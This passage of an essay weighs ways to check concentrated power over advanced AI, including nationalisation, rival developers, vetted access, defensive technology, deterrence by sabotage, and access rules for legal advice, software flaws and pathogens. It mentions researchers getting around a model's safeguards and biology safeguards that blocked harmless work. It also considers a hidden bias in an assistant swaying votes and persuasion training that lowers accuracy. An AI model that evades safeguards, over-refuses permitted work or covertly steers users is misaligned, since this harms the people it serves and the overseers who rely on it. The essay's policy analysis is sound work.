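A company with a stronger veto would itself be dangerous. The department originally justified its label partly by claiming that Anthropic could interfere with Claude after delivery. The U.S. District Court found that Anthropic had no such access. With that access, an unelected company could have disabled a country's armed forces in the middle of a war. Anthropic's chief executive accepted that military decisions belonged to the department and said that the company had never objected to a particular operation. A republican would still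 ask what would stop a later chief executive from objecting to one.

Abiri thinks legislatures and treaties should decide whether AI may choose bombing targets, because the answer should not depend on one chief executive's courage. A law could impose Anthropic's two limits on every supplier, so that the government could not avoid them by switching suppliers and the decision would no longer be up to the company. But 80,000 Hours warns that giving officials more control over AI companies could make it easier for those officials to seize power.

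Employees can restrain their company. In 2018, protests by thousands of Google's staff led it to give up its part in Project Maven, a military programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The programme continued with other contractors, and by 2026 Claude was running inside Palantir's version of it. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless its board brought back Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just dismissed. He returned within days. The staff had overruled the board that was supposed to supervise him, so their power was not obviously a safeguard. But a chief executive whose AI agents did nearly all the company's work would not have to worry about his staff leaving.

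## How do proposals for AI combine the two routes?

If a company's staff can no longer restrain it, people outside the company have to. Most proposals for advanced AI rely partly on rivals who can resist one another and partly on public rules. They differ mainly in how many organisations would hold the strongest systems and who could stop those organisations.

| Proposal | Who holds the strongest AI | Who checks the holders | How it could fail |
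|---|---|---|---|
| One public project | A single organisation | The governments that own it | It becomes too strong for them to control |
| Rival developers | Several companies | Competitors, customers and regulators | The companies race or collude |
| Vetted access | Developers and the users they approve | Whoever sets the conditions for approval | Favouritism, or an open model that catches up |
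| Defences first | Many people | Potential victims, who become harder to hurt | An attack arrives before the defence |
| Local control within shared rules | Developers, though each profession governs its own use | Professional bodies, insurers, buyers and the state | Professions protect themselves, and developers stay powerful |

### One project under public control

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a Forethought research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, considers merging Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do almost any work a person can. A single project would have no domestic competitor, so it could take longer to make its systems safe. The note weighs this advantage against the power the project would have. A single project might also be easier to protect from theft, but China might respond by speeding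 up its own work and trying harder to steal the models. Hadshar and Davidson tentatively conclude that merging Western developers would do more harm than good.

Their main worry is that a single project would face fewer checks. A competitor has the expertise to recognise misconduct, can gain from exposing it, and has to sell its products to stay in business. A government could require a single project to sell access and publish its risk assessments, but the government could later drop those requirements.

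Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* describes a version with stronger checks, modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that governments set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough to win any ordinary decision alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founding countries. Any four of the smaller founders could therefore block a deployment that the United States wanted, though the other members together could never outvote it. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights and have access to switches that shut down the data centres.

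These vetoes protect the founders much better than they protect anyone else. The note concedes that the plan underrepresents most of the world's population. A country that had little part in making the rules could lose all AI-related trade if it trained a very large model without the project's permission.

The members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of building AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The Romans set a similar time limit on dictators, who held almost unlimited power in an emergency for up to six months. The limit failed when Julius Caesar had an army that nobody in Rome could match. A project that built AGI first might be in a similar position, since Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that it could become a de facto world government. In *AI centralization and the One Ring*, Owen Cotton-Barratt compares such a project to Tolkien's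 ring, though he accepts that many separate developers may find it harder to maintain high safety standards.

Some people would settle for national ownership. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman argues that oligarchs should not control a weapon of mass destruction. Adam Thierer opposes government control in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026). He notes that people have demanded it in every major technological revolution, but that history doesn't show whether AI is different.

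*Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026), gives a better reason for caution. nonplus puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23 per cent, assuming that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arrives this century and reliably obeys its controllers. Most of that risk involves a head of government. Routes that involve only company leaders add up to about 8 per cent, because a company has to overcome its own government. These are largely gut estimates, but the reasoning counts against nationalisation, which would put the company and the government under the same control.

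### Rivals that race or collude

Keeping several AI developers preserves some of these obstacles. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam (2026) calls concentrated power the greatest risk and argues that defenders of critical infrastructure need broad access to AI. Rivals also look for one another's mistakes. Researchers at Amazon, which builds its own models, got around Fable's safeguards.

But a company that spends an extra month on testing may lose customers to one that doesn't. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that could move faster by taking less care. They found that adding teams could make a disaster more likely, and that letting each team know how far the others had got could do the same.

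Suppose five developers promise to test every new model for an extra month, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of keeping its word. The chance that all five will do so is only 59 per cent, and one defection may tempt the others to defect too. The same weakness can protect the public from a secret agreement to raise prices, since any of the five can profit by breaking it.

But companies sometimes keep such agreements. In the 2000s, Apple, Google and several other technology companies secretly agreed not to recruit one another's engineers, which took away some of the engineers' power to leave. The agreements ended only after the American government investigated. Competition among AI developers therefore requires one law that makes them all test their models and another that stops them from conspiring against customers or staff. Competition authorities would also have to let companies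 cooperate on safety, because an agreement to delay products can look like a cartel.

### Vetted access

Developers can also give the public most of a model's abilities and reserve the most dangerous ones for approved users, as Anthropic does with Fable and Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable's safeguards pass some questions to a weaker model, on average in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026) reports that about 150 organisations had received an earlier preview of Mythos since April. By November, organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for the newest version, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

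Most users lose little under this arrangement, and defenders can start repairing their systems before attackers have equally good tools. But the average doesn't show which users are affected most. If Fable's safeguards interrupted every session for one user in 20 and none for the rest, the average would still be only 5 per cent. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut its biology blocks by about 85 per cent in August because they were catching too much harmless work. It still barred work such as virology and toxicology. Many biologists benefited, but they had to wait for Anthropic to make the change.

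Konwinski's complaint that private companies make such decisions alone applies here too, and governments can also withdraw access, as the June export controls showed. A vetted user therefore depends on both the company and the government for access. Published conditions and a right of appeal would reduce the power of both, as would letting other bodies approve users. For example, a health regulator could vouch for a hospital.

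### Building defences first

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, would rather make attacks less effective than decide who may have the tools to attack. In *d/acc* (2025), short for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration, he proposes building technologies that favour defence without giving more power to central authorities. He thinks free societies do best when defence is easy. When it is hard, he expects a war of all against all and eventually rule by the strongest.

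A good air filter in a school fits his proposal because it protects children from natural and engineered viruses without giving anyone power over the children. But an attacker needs to find only one serious kind of attack that defenders can't stop. Many defences also protect people who haven't paid for them, so private buyers will probably spend too little on them unless governments help.

Buterin has also suggested an emergency brake in case defence falls behind. Large AI chips would run only if three international bodies approved them every week, and each approval would cover every such chip in the world. In Pettit's terms, the bodies would have discretionary power, because they could stop everyone, but not discriminatory power, because they could not stop one company and let its rivals continue.

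In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also want to make society harder to hurt. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and think it must become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want safety to depend only on training models well or keeping them out of the wrong hands. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that limiting AI to a few companies would make society more fragile, because everyone would depend on the same few systems.

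Kapoor and colleagues also argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast its capabilities improve. This should give society some time to prepare, but it also slows preparation. A hospital that takes five years to adopt AI may take just as long to replace its old computers, whereas a criminal can start using a new model in an afternoon.

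### Local control within shared rules

In the Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails*, Alex Chalmers rejects the idea that communities should build and run their own small AI models instead of relying on large companies. He thinks communities would lack the money and authority to maintain such a system, and that organised minorities could take over their meetings. He prefers the arrangements that the political economist Elinor Ostrom studied, in which people who use a shared resource govern it within wider rules. In eastern Spain, for example, associations of farmers share out the water in each canal, and a court in Valencia settles their disputes.

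For AI, this would mean that cancer doctors set the rules for its use in cancer care, because they learn what works by treating patients. A licensing body could refuse to certify practices that rely on unsafe tools, an insurer could charge those practices more, and a public hospital could refuse to buy the tools. A developer would then have to satisfy several institutions instead of capturing one regulator. Governments would still handle the security of model weights and set thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

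One reader replied that taxi drivers might call a technology unsafe because it threatened their jobs. Kapoor and colleagues cite bans on AI legal advice as an example of protecting existing arrangements at the public's expense. Chalmers concedes that no number of local institutions can undo the concentration of power among frontier developers. His proposal limits what these developers can do to doctors and patients, but leaves open who controls the strongest systems.

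### Could one ruler with AI be good enough?

A few writers on AI safety think that concentrated control might turn out well even without checks. They argue that past rulers did most of their harm because they feared rivals, wanted other people's wealth or believed flatterers. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence would have no rivals to fear and could make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing himself. These writers think most such rulers would be generous, since most people wish others well. They also fear that if many people had AI that could invent new weapons, the most ruthless would strike first.

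Leopold II is a difficult case for this view. People in Belgium, where he shared power with a parliament, were fairly safe from him, but in the Congo, which he ruled alone, his agents forced people to collect rubber and killed or maimed many who failed to collect enough. Defenders of concentrated control can reply that a ruler with machines would not need anyone's labour, but such a ruler would also have no practical reason to keep his subjects alive.

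A republican would object even to a generous ruler. Windows on Theory describes the image of an AI "benevolent dictator" and notes that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has suggested that AI systems might one day decide how to distribute resources. People who received a fortune every year, but could lose it whenever the giver changed his mind, would live far better than the slave of a kindly master, but they would depend on someone else's goodwill in the same way.

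This answer does not prove that concentrated control is always the worst option. If the only alternative were a war with unstoppable weapons, a republican could reasonably choose domination over death. But nobody knows that those are the only choices, and people who handed over all their power could not take it back if they turned out to be wrong.

### Deterrence between states

A country with excellent domestic checks can still fear a foreign government with stronger AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that states deter one another by threatening sabotage, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state seemed about to gain a decisive lead, its rivals could secretly interfere with its training runs, attack the power supply to its data centres or, as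 a last resort, bomb the data centres. Because each state would expect this, none would have much reason to race ahead. The proposal also includes controls on AI chips and model weights to keep dangerous systems away from terrorists.

Peter Wildeford, a forecaster, replied in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that states would struggle to see how close a rival had come or to agree on what would justify an attack. They also could not be sure of doing lasting damage. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, for example, Iraq responded by expanding its nuclear weapons programme in secret.

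Sabotage also has to come earlier than nuclear retaliation, because a state must strike before its rival succeeds rather than after it has been attacked. It may misjudge what its rival is doing. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered such criticisms by arguing that spies can follow AI projects fairly well and that states already live with vague red lines.

*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that states make clear what would provoke sabotage, build data centres away from cities and consider inspections. These measures would reduce the danger of a mistake. They would also make the plan more like a treaty, because states would share rules for judging a rival's conduct. Countries too weak to sabotage anyone would still have to rely on the restraint of those that could.

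### Advice, software flaws and pathogens

Giving legal and political advice, finding software flaws, and designing pathogens call for different mixtures of these proposals. This is because these capabilities differ in how much damage one user can do, how quickly others can repair it, and how much they help weaker people resist stronger ones.

Legal advice can greatly help someone like the tenant facing eviction. One user can do only limited harm with it, and a court can usually correct a bad argument. With political advice, the larger danger comes from a provider whose model advises millions of people. If 50 million American voters asked the same assistant about an election, and a hidden bias changed one vote in 100, it would change 500,000 votes. In 2020, about 43,000 votes across three states separated Joe Biden from a tie in the electoral college.

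Such influence is plausible. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Some kinds of additional training made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Broad access through several competing providers, including open models, therefore suits legal and political advice. Public rules could require providers to disclose who pays to influence their answers. Professional bodies should probably have less say here than in medicine, because lawyers gain when a ban removes cheap competition.

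For software flaws, there is a good case for giving defenders the capability first and everyone else soon afterwards. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which performed about as well as Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, 148 days (about five months) after Anthropic released Mythos 5. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and its makers use early access to repair 30 per cent of the remaining flaws each month. After five months, about 17 will be left. A company that had to wait for the open model would still have all 100 flaws when attackers got it too.

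Choosing the early users is therefore a way to protect the public, and a developer should not do it alone. A public authority could publish the conditions for access and pay for hospitals and water companies to install fixes. The approved users would also have some power over everyone else, but that power would last only a few months because open models are so close behind.

The ability to design pathogens calls for much tighter and longer restrictions. Ordinary people would lose little countervailing power without it, because hardly anyone needs a dangerous virus to resist a landlord or a government. A pathogen could also cause enormous harm that would be very slow to repair. A few approved laboratories could use the capability under public rules, while governments checked DNA orders and paid for vaccines and cleaner air. Researchers who were refused access would need a way to appeal, and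 nearly every country with a capable developer or DNA supplier would have to cooperate.

This is difficult because one model often has all three capabilities. A company can filter requests by topic only if it hosts the model itself. If it publishes the weights, it has to leave dangerous material out of the training data. When Moonshot tried this with hacking material, the model kept most of its hacking skill.

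Virology may be easier to remove, since lawyers and programmers rarely need it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models kept their other abilities and resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training intended to teach them the missing material. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied in a question, and they were far smaller than Kimi. If the method also works on much larger models, developers could publish the weights of models that give good legal advice but very little help with making a virus.
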